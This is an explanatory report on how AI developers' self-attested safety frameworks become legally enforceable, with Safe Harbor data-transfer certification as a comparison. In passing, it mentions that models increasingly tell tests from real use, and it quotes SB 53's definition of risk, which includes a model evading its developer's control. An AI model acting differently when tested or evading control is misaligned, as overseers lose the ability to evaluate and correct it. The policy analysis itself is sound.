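# Self-attestation to AI safety frameworks and the limits of complaint-driven enforcement

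## Self-attestation and the steps from a false claim to a penalty

Self-attestation is a company's own statement, made without an outside check, that it meets a stated set of requirements. Governments have long accepted such statements from manufacturers, firms that send personal data abroad and defence contractors. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (the exact definition varies slightly by law), now make them too. They publish documents on how they handle severe risks and state that they follow those documents. Most of this is still voluntary, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. A company can write a false statement as easily as a true one, so much depends on what happens to companies that make false ones.

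### Who makes the statement and who checks it

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows an international standard in defining attestation as a statement, issued after a review and a decision, that a product or organisation has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. The issuer can be the supplier, which NIST calls the first party, the buyer (the second party) or an independent body (the third party).

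A bakery that prints "no nuts" on a bag of biscuits, based on its own recipe, is attesting for itself. Carnahan and Phelps note that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent laboratories to test children's products. No official has to approve a toy before it goes on sale, but a drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the evidence and given permission. An older US federal rule, which LegalFix's *Section 287.2* reproduces, excludes such permissions from the definition of conformity assessment.

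Testing and attesting are separate acts. A laboratory reports results, and somebody must then decide what they mean and sign a declaration. A first-party declaration can therefore rest on an outside check, as when a kettle maker signs its own declaration based on an independent laboratory's report. Self-attestation in the strict sense involves no outside check.

Two related terms come from law. A declaration of conformity is a manufacturer's signed statement that a product meets the legal requirements that apply to it. Self-certification is self-attestation that a company files under a formal scheme, usually with an entry in a public register. Lawmakers use the term "self-certification", but Carnahan and Phelps keep the word "certification" for third parties, so to a standards specialist the term is close to a contradiction.

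States accept a company's word mostly for practical reasons. The company does the work, so the state pays very little at first, and nobody waits for an inspector. The company also knows its product better than the state does, because it has the design files, the test results and the engineers who remember what went wrong. An outside examiner would have to learn all this before being useful. Trade commitments are another reason. Carnahan and Phelps explain that members of the World Trade Organization have agreed not to apply assessment procedures to imports more strictly than is necessary for adequate confidence, given the risks.

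According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where the consequences of non-conformity are low, where there are suitable penalties for putting bad products on the market, and/or where those products can be removed from it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists high risks from non-compliance among the reasons to use third-party testing instead.

Frontier AI is an awkward candidate for self-attestation under the NIST guidance. Developers write safety frameworks because the harm could be severe, so low consequences cannot justify self-attestation. Withdrawal is only a partial remedy. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a copy that thieves or members of the public have already downloaded. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that it is difficult to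 stop a model's capabilities from spreading. The remaining option is penalties, and the "and/or" in the guidance means that these alone might be enough if they work.

### What an AI safety framework contains

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts and the safeguards it then applies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks, which differ considerably in detail, though most share the same basic structure.

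AI safety frameworks start from risk categories. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Within a category, developers usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must take further measures. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could introduce unprecedented new routes. In the text that METR quotes, a model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background create a known threat.

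When a model crosses a threshold, the company needs safeguards to protect the model's weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model) from theft and to limit what users can get the model to do. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the company's risk reports and decide how they affect deployment. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision there. Outside experts may comment at some of these companies, but the company's own officers and governing bodies give the approval.

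A developer that says it follows its framework is attesting to several kinds of commitment. An outsider could check some of them by date, such as Anthropic's undertaking to publish a risk report every three to six months. Others depend on the developer's judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High-capability model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting that document in August 2026. Anthropic also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It promises either to keep to the safeguards described in its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy changes, so changing a safeguard does not necessarily break a promise. A blanket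 statement of compliance covers all of these at once, and it is hard for a developer to attest falsely to the parts that depend on its own judgement.

It may also be unclear which document the company means. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework and explains how its practices align with new legal requirements. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. "We follow our safety framework" could refer to either kind of document, and a regulator may have authority over only one.

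### Joining a scheme, having a policy, following the policy

People who talk about a company's "safety commitments" often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

One claim a company can make is that it has joined a scheme. Anyone can check this quickly against a list of signatories or a public register, but the check confirms only that the company joined. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, for example, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to publish a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the results, still listed a group of signatories in December 2025 that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

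A company may also claim that it has a policy. Anyone can assess this claim by reading the document, which has a date and a version number, though readers may disagree about what counts as a policy. According to METR, for example, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.

The most important claim is that the company does what its policy requires, and neither the register nor the document shows whether this is true. The evidence consists of test results and their dates, records of who approved a release and what information they had, security settings, and employee complaints. Nearly all of it is held inside the company. OpenAI, for instance, relies on its own continuing legal and compliance reviews to ensure that its risk management adheres to the Frontier Governance Framework, and on a yearly assessment that it also conducts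 itself.

A compliance review is an outside assessment of whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic undertakes to commission one about once a year, but limits it to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". Even a true claim to follow a framework is not a claim that the model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A developer could therefore run every test it promised and still miss the danger.

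### Five steps, and one invented developer

Suppose that a company claims to follow its framework and does not. Before it suffers for that, five things have to happen:

Step 1: The claim has legal force, meaning that some rule makes it unlawful for the claim to be false.

Step 2: Something prompts an inquiry.

Step 3: The regulator can see the evidence.

Step 4: The regulator can prove a breach.

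Step 5: The penalty is large enough to matter to the company.

Anderljung and colleagues asked for much the same things in broader terms: standards, a way for regulators to get information about AI development, and an authority able to identify and penalize non-compliance. They thought voluntary certification might help but would probably not be enough without government intervention. This view is notable because the paper's listed contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

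Larkmoor, an invented developer, promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and to add strong safeguards before release if the model crosses a set threshold. It tests a model, which falls just short of the threshold. Its engineers then train the model for three more weeks, and it becomes noticeably better at biology. With a competitor about to launch, Larkmoor skips a second round of tests. Its safety chief signs off based on the old results, and the company publishes a report with the sentence "We tested and released this model in accordance with our safety framework." That sentence is false, or at least hard to defend.

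The regulator first needs a rule that the sentence breaks. That rule might come from consumer protection law, which bans deception, meaning a statement or omission likely to mislead people about something that matters to their decisions. It might also come from a government contract, or from one of the new AI statutes that require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If no such rule covers Larkmoor's report, the regulator has no case even though the company's claim is false.

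Even if a rule does cover the claim, someone still has to investigate it. Under complaint-driven enforcement, the regulator opens a case only after a complaint, a referral or a public incident, and it is not obvious where a complaint about Larkmoor would come from. Its customers see a model that works well and cannot tell from the product that the test results were three weeks out of date. A few engineers know, and one of them might use an internal channel like Anthropic's, which lets staff report suspected non-compliance anonymously. But those reports go to the company's own officers and Board. If the engineer raises the matter internally and her managers persuade her to drop it, the matter ends before the regulator hears of it.

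Under proactive enforcement, she would not have to make that decision, because the regulator picks firms or products to check without waiting for a complaint. In product safety, this usually takes the form of market surveillance, in which public authorities check goods already on sale. But the regulator must pay for inspectors who understand the product, and self-attestation was appealing in large part because it avoided that expense.

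If the engineer does write to the regulator, the regulator may ask Larkmoor for its test logs. Larkmoor must produce them if the regulator has compulsory powers, meaning legal powers to make a company hand over documents, answer questions or admit inspectors. Without those powers, the regulator may receive only a letter and a copy of Larkmoor's published report. Public reports have gaps, often for good reasons. Anthropic, for example, allows itself redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and a developer could plausibly withhold biological test logs on more than one of those grounds. The inquiry then ends without the records needed to check the allegation. This may happen even when the regulator has full powers, if nobody at Larkmoor kept the logs.

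The regulator can now see from the logs that the tests ended in March and the training ended in April. Larkmoor's lawyers reply that the company promised to test every new model, that three weeks of extra training do not make a model new, and that the safety chief considered the point and used the judgement the framework gives her. A court might well accept this. Larkmoor chose the wording of its promise. If it had promised to test the final version of each model before release, the two dates would have been enough to prove the breach.

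Finally, suppose that the regulator wins. It orders Larkmoor to correct the report and pay a fine, and the fine comes to less than the company earned by launching ahead of its competitor. Larkmoor pays, and the following spring it has no financial reason to behave differently. (How likely the fine was in the first place also enters into that calculation.)

Strength at one step does not make up for failure at another. A very large fine is no threat to a company that nobody will investigate, and a regulator can't use wide powers to demand documents until there is a case. Even if each step is likely to succeed, the chance that all of them will is much lower. As an invented example, if each of the first four steps succeeded four times in five, given success at the steps before it, only about two false claims in five would reach a penalty.

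The enforcement gap is the difference between the breaches that occur and those that a regulator can find, prove and penalise. It is hard to measure because a breach that nobody complains about leaves the regulator with no record, whereas a case that collapses for lack of proof at least leaves a file. If a regulator has penalised hardly any companies, its list of penalties can't show whether the companies are honest or the regulator has not heard about the dishonest ones.

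## How a voluntary safety promise acquires legal force

Breaking a promise is generally not illegal. Contract law protects people who gave something in return for a promise, and people who read a safety framework on a company's website have usually given nothing in return. Larkmoor's statement, "We tested and released this model in accordance with our safety framework," can therefore be false without being unlawful, unless another rule applies. In the United States, the broadest such rule is the federal ban on deceiving consumers.

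### The federal test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, lists the test's three elements in its 2026 comments to the agency. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about a product.

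The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, calls it well settled that motive is irrelevant. Larkmoor's safety chief may have sincerely believed that the old test results were good enough, but the FTC could still find the sentence deceptive.

A vague statement may escape liability. The 1983 statement exempts "puffery", obviously exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and generally exempts opinions that the speaker really holds. Sayyed classes the AI slogan "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery. The practical question is whether evidence could prove the claim false. A test log could disprove "we test every new model before release", but "we care deeply about safety" is too vague for any record to disprove. Many commitments in safety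 frameworks fall somewhere between. If a developer says that it judged a risk "sufficiently minimized", a regulator can disprove the statement if nobody made that judgement, but will struggle if somebody made it badly.

A literally true sentence can also mislead. Suppose Larkmoor had written, "We tested this model for biological risks before release." Larkmoor did test a version of the model before release, but most readers would take the sentence to mean the version they are using, which is an implied claim. As Sayyed explains, the FTC may rely on its own reading where the implied meaning is reasonably clear from the words. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, of how consumers understand them. A correction buried in the terms of service does not fix this, though a clear and prominent one can.

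Materiality is harder to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and Sayyed adds that claims about a product's central characteristics, including its safety, properly carry the same presumption. Larkmoor could still try to rebut the presumption. Consumer cases usually concern the buyer's own safety, but a biological weapon would mostly hurt people who had never used Larkmoor's model, and few people choose a chatbot by reading about its biology tests. The FTC would have a stronger case with corporate customers. If a hospital or bank asked about the framework before it signed, and Larkmoor's sales staff sent over the report, the sentence was plainly relevant to the purchase.

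The FTC's existing AI cases do not settle the point. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), in joint *Comments* to the agency, list actions over the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, a chatbot that supposedly replaced a lawyer, facial recognition, weapons screening, and the earnings customers could expect from a conversational AI product. Each concerned a company's claim about what its product could do for the customer, not a developer's account of its own safety procedures.

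### California's wider test

Most states have their own consumer protection laws. California's Unfair Competition Law matters most here because many developers are headquartered there. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act or practice, and each of the three is a separate ground for a lawsuit.

A business practice that violates another statute is generally also "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, which adds its own remedies. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive members of the public, which is a much broader test than the one for ordinary fraud. "Unfair" is the least predictable of the three terms, and California courts disagree about how to apply it in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against the company's reasons for it, while others look for a violation of a policy already set out in legislation.

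The attorney general, district attorneys, and some city and county lawyers can sue. A private person can sue only after losing money or property because of the practice. This makes it hard for Larkmoor's subscribers to sue, because they paid for a capable model and received one. A subscriber would probably have to argue that she would have paid less, or nothing, had she known about the skipped tests.

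A developer might object that its framework is a contribution to public debate, not advertising. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political and scientific speech far more than commercial speech, so the outcome could depend on how a court classifies the framework. The California Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters, and a California resident sued, alleging that they contained false statements. The court treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case without deciding the question, and the parties settled. Safety reports look similar to Nike's letters, but a court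 outside California would not have to follow the ruling.

### The 2026 dispute over the FTC's reach

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a much more ambitious use of its deception power in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in the Federal Register. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had directed the agency to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments until the end of July (FTC, 2026).

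The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers in their marketing, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim at the best output that technology and resources allow. It concludes that a company deceives those consumers if it secretly steers its model towards ideological goals. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) notes that honest errors caused by the technology's limitations are not deceptive by themselves, and that companies may impose restrictions to prevent cyberattacks.

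Commenters with quite different politics objected. Sayyed, whose comment the think tank TechFreedom published, argues that the FTC assumed the whole industry had made a promise, when it needed to find that promise in each company's actual statements. The agency had cited a figure that consumers accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how companies train the models. ICLE points to the warnings that developers already give, such as OpenAI's statement that accuracy will never reach 100%. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories go further and want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that Section 5 governs what a company claims about its product but gives the agency no authority over what an expressive product says, just as it gives none over bias in a newspaper.

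Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a *Public Comment* for the Cato Institute, contrast the older cases the FTC relied on with the AI slogans it quoted. The older cases concerned measurable things, such as a health benefit claimed without a supporting scientific study or a fee that customers didn't know about. The slogans included a description of Anthropic's Claude as trained "to be safe, accurate, and secure", which Inserra and colleagues regard as an aspiration that no test could confirm.

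For safety frameworks, the critics' concessions matter more than their objections. Sayyed accepts that traditional deception analysis applies "without modification" when a company makes an express, falsifiable claim about what an AI system can do and lacks evidence for it. ICLE says that the FTC may investigate whether providers honour their concrete representations. The three advocacy groups accept the FTC's authority over marketing claims and representations about security. Larkmoor's sentence is specific and checkable, so it is much closer to these agreed cases than to the disputed ones about slogans and political bias. The new step would be applying deception analysis to a company's internal procedures.

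The dispute affects vaguer statements, because a general boast about safety might support a case if the FTC's broad reading prevailed. If critics of that reading prevail, a developer's lawyers have good reason to remove numbers and dates from its public documents.

The broad reading could also cause trouble for companies that do follow their frameworks. Sayyed points out that if a company has not disclosed its safety refusals, a user who runs into one has formally been diverted from her request as much as a user who gets an answer with a hidden political slant. Inserra and colleagues give the example of Fable 5, an Anthropic model that passes some dangerous questions to less capable models. A framework that openly describes such limits would help the developer, because adequate disclosure changes what users can reasonably expect.

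### SB 53 and the duty to follow one's own framework

Deception law applies only once a company chooses to make a claim. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to make one and keep to it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The details below come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as last amended before it passed. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

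The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that is already public in much the same form do not count.

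A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with," and publish a framework describing how it approaches these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. But the committee stresses that the bill does not prescribe particular standards. Each developer sets its own, so it can comply with SB 53 by keeping undemanding promises.

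Among other topics, the framework must describe how the developer decides whether it has modified a model substantially enough to need new disclosures. A careful developer would say whether three more weeks of training count, but Larkmoor could choose a definition lenient enough to allow what it did.

A developer could also change its framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. A company can still lower its standards, but the change becomes visible. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that the law ensures companies cannot quietly abandon these commitments. It is somewhat unclear which version binds a developer that changes its framework, releases a model the next day and publishes the new text three weeks later.

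### False statements and good faith

SB 53 also contains two bans on materially false or misleading statements. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that the first applies to all frontier developers, large or small, and covers statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The second applies only to large frontier developers and covers statements about compliance with their frameworks. Neither ban depends on what consumers care about when they buy a product, so both largely avoid the difficulty over materiality that arises in an FTC case.

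A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Larkmoor's safety chief probably meets the first condition, because she thought the old results were good enough. Her case is weaker on the second, because she knew that training had continued and that no one had repeated the tests. In the online discussion of the summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one commenter guessed that bad faith or unreasonableness would be hard to prove in court. Another feared that the ban would teach companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and a third replied that the law makes them publish something about it anyway.

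The legislature added this exception late. The committee lists it among the changes meant to answer the bill's opponents, alongside a lower maximum fine and the removal of independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

According to the committee, the good-faith exception covers only statements, not the duty to comply with the framework. California's attorney general could therefore accept that Larkmoor's sentence was an honest and reasonable mistake and still bring a case over the missing test. The biggest change SB 53 makes is that skipping a promised test is itself a breach. Under deception law, the breach is misleading people, so a company that skips a test and says nothing about it may avoid liability.

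Much then depends on which document the company has promised to follow. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework is its framework for SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If Anthropic broke a commitment found only in the voluntary policy, it would probably not breach the duty to comply. But if it falsely claimed to have kept that commitment, it could still violate the wider ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk, because that ban does not mention any particular document.

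ZwillGen describes SB 53's civil penalties as applying to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing them. The "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law might fill this gap, but a court would first have to decide that the legislature did not mean SB 53's own remedies to be exclusive.

### New York, Illinois and the absence of a federal law

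Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version is weaker than the original bill and closely follows California's model. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, and they face civil action for false statements. These duties take effect on 1 January 2027, so New York prosecutors have to rely on older law until then.

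*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the RAISE Act changed before it was signed. An early version required third-party evaluation, while the signed text only requires developers to disclose whether they used any. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, but the act lacks the whistleblower protections found in most comparable laws. New York also gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

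Illinois' SB 315, which CSIS described in June 2026 as recently approved, has the same core as the other two: a published framework, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. It differs mainly in making third-party evaluation mandatory. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while those that resemble existing industry practice have become law. This helps explain why the laws mostly attach legal consequences to a document that companies were already writing.

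No federal law currently overrides these state laws. CSIS found no federal framework statute as of June 2026, and the White House's September agreement with AI companies is voluntary, so it does not override them either. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and that an attempt to add the moratorium to a defence bill also failed.

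The administration then issued an executive order in December 2025, setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to restrict some federal funding. A president cannot repeal a state law by order. A court would have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The FTC made its proposal partly to establish such a conflict, arguing that a state law conflicts with Section 5 if it requires a company to deceive its customers.

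Sayyed, ICLE and the three advocacy groups all reject the argument in the form the FTC gave it. A policy statement lacks the force of law, and a company can usually obey both sets of rules by changing its model as the state requires and telling customers about the change. The argument looks weaker still against SB 53, which forbids developers to lie about their safety practices and so has the same aim as a federal ban on deception.

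*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes one exception to the law. Where a developer's contract with a federal body strictly conflicts with SB 53, the contract prevails on that point. Congress could also pass a law that overrides the states, as the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 urged. If Congress did so without enacting comparable duties, a large developer would no longer have a statutory duty to follow its framework, and regulators would again have to ask whether it had deceived anybody.

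### Agreements with a government

A promise can also become binding because the company makes it to a public authority that wants something in return. The best-known example in AI dates from October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by a nonprofit foundation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, oversees charitable assets in the state and could have gone to court to oppose the change, but he signed a memorandum of understanding with the company instead.

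Under that memorandum, directors who decide on safety and security matters may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee keeps the power to require safeguards or halt a release. OpenAI also agreed to keep the attorney general informed of significant changes to its governance.

Unlike a safety framework, these terms settle who makes decisions and what those people may consider, and they specify very little about which tests a model must pass. OpenAI could follow the agreement perfectly and still misapply a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. If it broke the agreement, the attorney general could cite a specific promise and would still have the powers over charities that led OpenAI to negotiate. How a court would enforce the memorandum is uncertain because nobody has tested it. Users and competitors were not parties to it and probably could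 not enforce it themselves.

Other agreements are narrower. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has arrangements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release. A company that agrees to this evaluation does not thereby promise the government that it will follow its own framework. A government buyer could write the framework into a purchase contract, and a breach of the framework would then also be a breach of contract.

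### What signing the EU Code proves

The European Union started from a statute, the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties bind a provider whether or not it has promised anything. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to fulfil them. Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to writing a safety framework, putting it into effect and reporting to the EU's AI Office on each model.

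Signing the Code shows that a company has chosen to use it to meet its obligations under the AI Act. The Act allows providers to rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until European technical standards are ready. Once they are, a provider that follows the standards will get a "presumption of conformity", so regulators must treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The Code gives no such presumption, and under its terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

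Refusing to sign proves equally little. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the European Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

If Larkmoor sold its model in Europe and had signed the Code, the Commission would argue that Larkmoor failed to assess the model's risks properly, as the Act requires, and would use the skipped test as evidence. It would not bring a case for breaking the Code itself. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. CSIS notes that EU rules cover more models than SB 53 does and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

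### Promises with no legal route of their own

Some promises, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, have neither a statute nor a contract behind them. No court or regulator can enforce the Seoul text itself. CSIS counts 20 signatories and groups the commitments with the lightest of the frameworks it compares.

The most recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (quoted in NDTV Profit), but it is voluntary and creates no duty that a court could enforce.

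Deception law can still apply to what a company says about such a promise. The easiest case is a false statement of present fact. If a signatory told customers that an external auditor had examined its controls when none had, the FTC could treat that like any other false product claim, provided it was material to customers. If the company says only that it signed, the statement is true and gives a regulator no basis for a deception case.

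Promises about the future are harder to enforce. A company that intended to hire an auditor and later changed its mind did not lie when it signed. If it never intended to hire one, it did lie, but a regulator would have to show what its executives intended at the time. The regulator has a stronger argument if the company drops the plan but leaves the promise on its website, because people who read the page will reasonably assume that the promise still holds. If the company takes the page down and says nothing more, the regulator would have to argue that the silence itself was misleading.

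California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from making false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. A signatory could therefore also break California law by falsely claiming to honour its Seoul commitments, although breaking the commitments would not necessarily violate SB 53.

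## Self-certification for data transfers from Europe to the United States

The FTC was using its deception power to enforce another kind of self-attestation long before anyone considered applying that power to AI safety frameworks. Since 2000, thousands of American companies have promised to handle Europeans' personal data according to agreed privacy principles. Like Larkmoor's sentence about its safety framework, these promises concern internal practices that customers can rarely see.

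The promises exist because the EU has generally prohibited companies from sending personal data abroad since 1995, a ban explained in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) by noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can lift the ban for a country by issuing an "adequacy decision", which declares that the country protects personal data well enough. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the Commission instead accepted individual American companies that signed up to the principles.

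There have been three self-certification schemes: Safe Harbor (2000), Privacy Shield (2016) and the Data Privacy Framework (2023). The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. Under all three, companies certify themselves to the US Department of Commerce, and the FTC acts against those that make false claims.

### One company's certification

Suppose a company in Ohio stored customer records for a German shoe retailer in 2010. The European Commission's 2013 review of the scheme, *Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens*, describes the steps such a company had to follow.

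A company joining Safe Harbor first wrote a privacy policy that committed it to the program's seven principles. These covered notice of why the company collected people's data, choice about some uses, transfers to others, people's access to their records, security, accuracy and enforcement. The company had to publish the policy and follow it.

The enforcement principle required the company to name an independent body to hear complaints. The company could choose a private dispute-resolution service or a panel of European data protection authorities, but it had to accept the panel if it handled employment records.

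The company then declared to the Commerce Department that it complied. Commerce reviewed the filing and added the company to a public list on its website. A year later the company had to file again, and if it did not, the list showed it as "not current". A company whose filing had lapsed still had to apply the principles to any data it had received as a member, for as long as it kept the data.

A shoe buyer who thought the company had misused her data would normally complain to the company and then to the body it had named. That body, or a European regulator, could refer the matter to the FTC, which had promised to prioritize referrals from European authorities. The FTC did not settle individual complaints, but it could treat a broken promise to follow the principles as a deceptive practice.

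Using the complaint body could be very expensive, whereas a complaint to a European regulator was free. Chris Connolly, a researcher at the consulting firm Galexia, told a European Parliament committee in *EU/US Safe Harbor* (2013) that 461 members had chosen the American Arbitration Association. It charged a $4,500 administration fee for a non-monetary dispute, and its arbitrators cost at least $120 an hour, with a four-hour minimum. The shoe buyer would have faced a bill of almost $5,000 to learn whether a company had misused her address. Some companies' policies required the consumer to pay or share such costs, and most did not mention them.

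According to the European Commission, the FTC received no complaints about Safe Harbor in the scheme's first ten years, and only a few referrals from European authorities in the three years before the review. The European panel had received four complaints by 2013, although more than half of the scheme's members had agreed to use it. The Commission warned that the lack of complaints did not prove the scheme worked, and asked for checks that did not depend on complaints.

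### What the Commerce Department checked

The Department of Commerce kept the list, so it knew whether the Ohio company had joined the scheme. It read the company's privacy policy to see whether the policy was suitable, but took the company's word that it followed the policy.

Commerce became stricter about the policies. It asked 18% of first-time applicants to improve their policies or applications in 2010, and 56% in 2013 through mid-September. The share of first-time applicants that were never added to the list rose from 6% to 12%. However, Commerce acknowledged in February 2013 that up to 10% of certified companies might not have posted a policy containing the required statement on their websites.

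The European Commission was more troubled that no one had fully evaluated what companies did. By December 2011 Commerce had removed 323 companies from the list. Most had closed, merged or been taken off at a parent company's request, and 41 had repeatedly failed to renew. None of the removals seems to have resulted from a compliance problem found by Commerce's own checks.

This left a lot of checking to the European companies that sent the data. In 2010 German regulators told exporters to confirm at least that an American recipient's certification was still valid. The German shoe retailer could do that in a few minutes using the public list, but it had no similarly quick way to find out what happened to its customers' records in Ohio.

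### Galexia's counts of false and deficient claims

Galexia's *The US Safe Harbor* (2008) tested the public list by comparing every entry with the listed company's website. It started with the 1,597 entries listed on 17 October and removed those that failed each successive test.

| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | – | 1,597 |
| Duplicate or test entry, or no European data collected | 26 | 1,571 |
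| Membership not current | 462 | 1,109 |
| Policy unreachable, or no mention of Safe Harbor in it | 184 | 925 |
| No complaint body named in the policy | 279 | 646 |
| Complaint body too expensive | 107 | 539 |
| False or outdated link to a complaint body or privacy seal | 34 | 505 |
| Policy available only by password or on request | 151 | 354 |
| Unauthorised seal, or a claim of official certification | 6 | 348 |

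Only 348 of the 1,109 current members, or 31%, passed. Some of the tests were stricter than others. Galexia decided for itself which complaint bodies were too expensive, although the scheme's rules required an affordable one. A company that had certified only its employees' records might have had a decent reason to keep its policy off the public web. But even without these two tests, at most 606 companies would have passed, so close to half of the members would still have failed on something that a visitor to their websites could see.

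The study checked companies against one of the seven principles, the one on enforcement. Galexia thought it unlikely that many of the 348 would satisfy the other six in detail, and noted that some privacy policies were two sentences long. That suspicion is reasonable, but the study did not test it. An outside researcher can see whether a company names a complaint body, but not whether it sells its customers' addresses.

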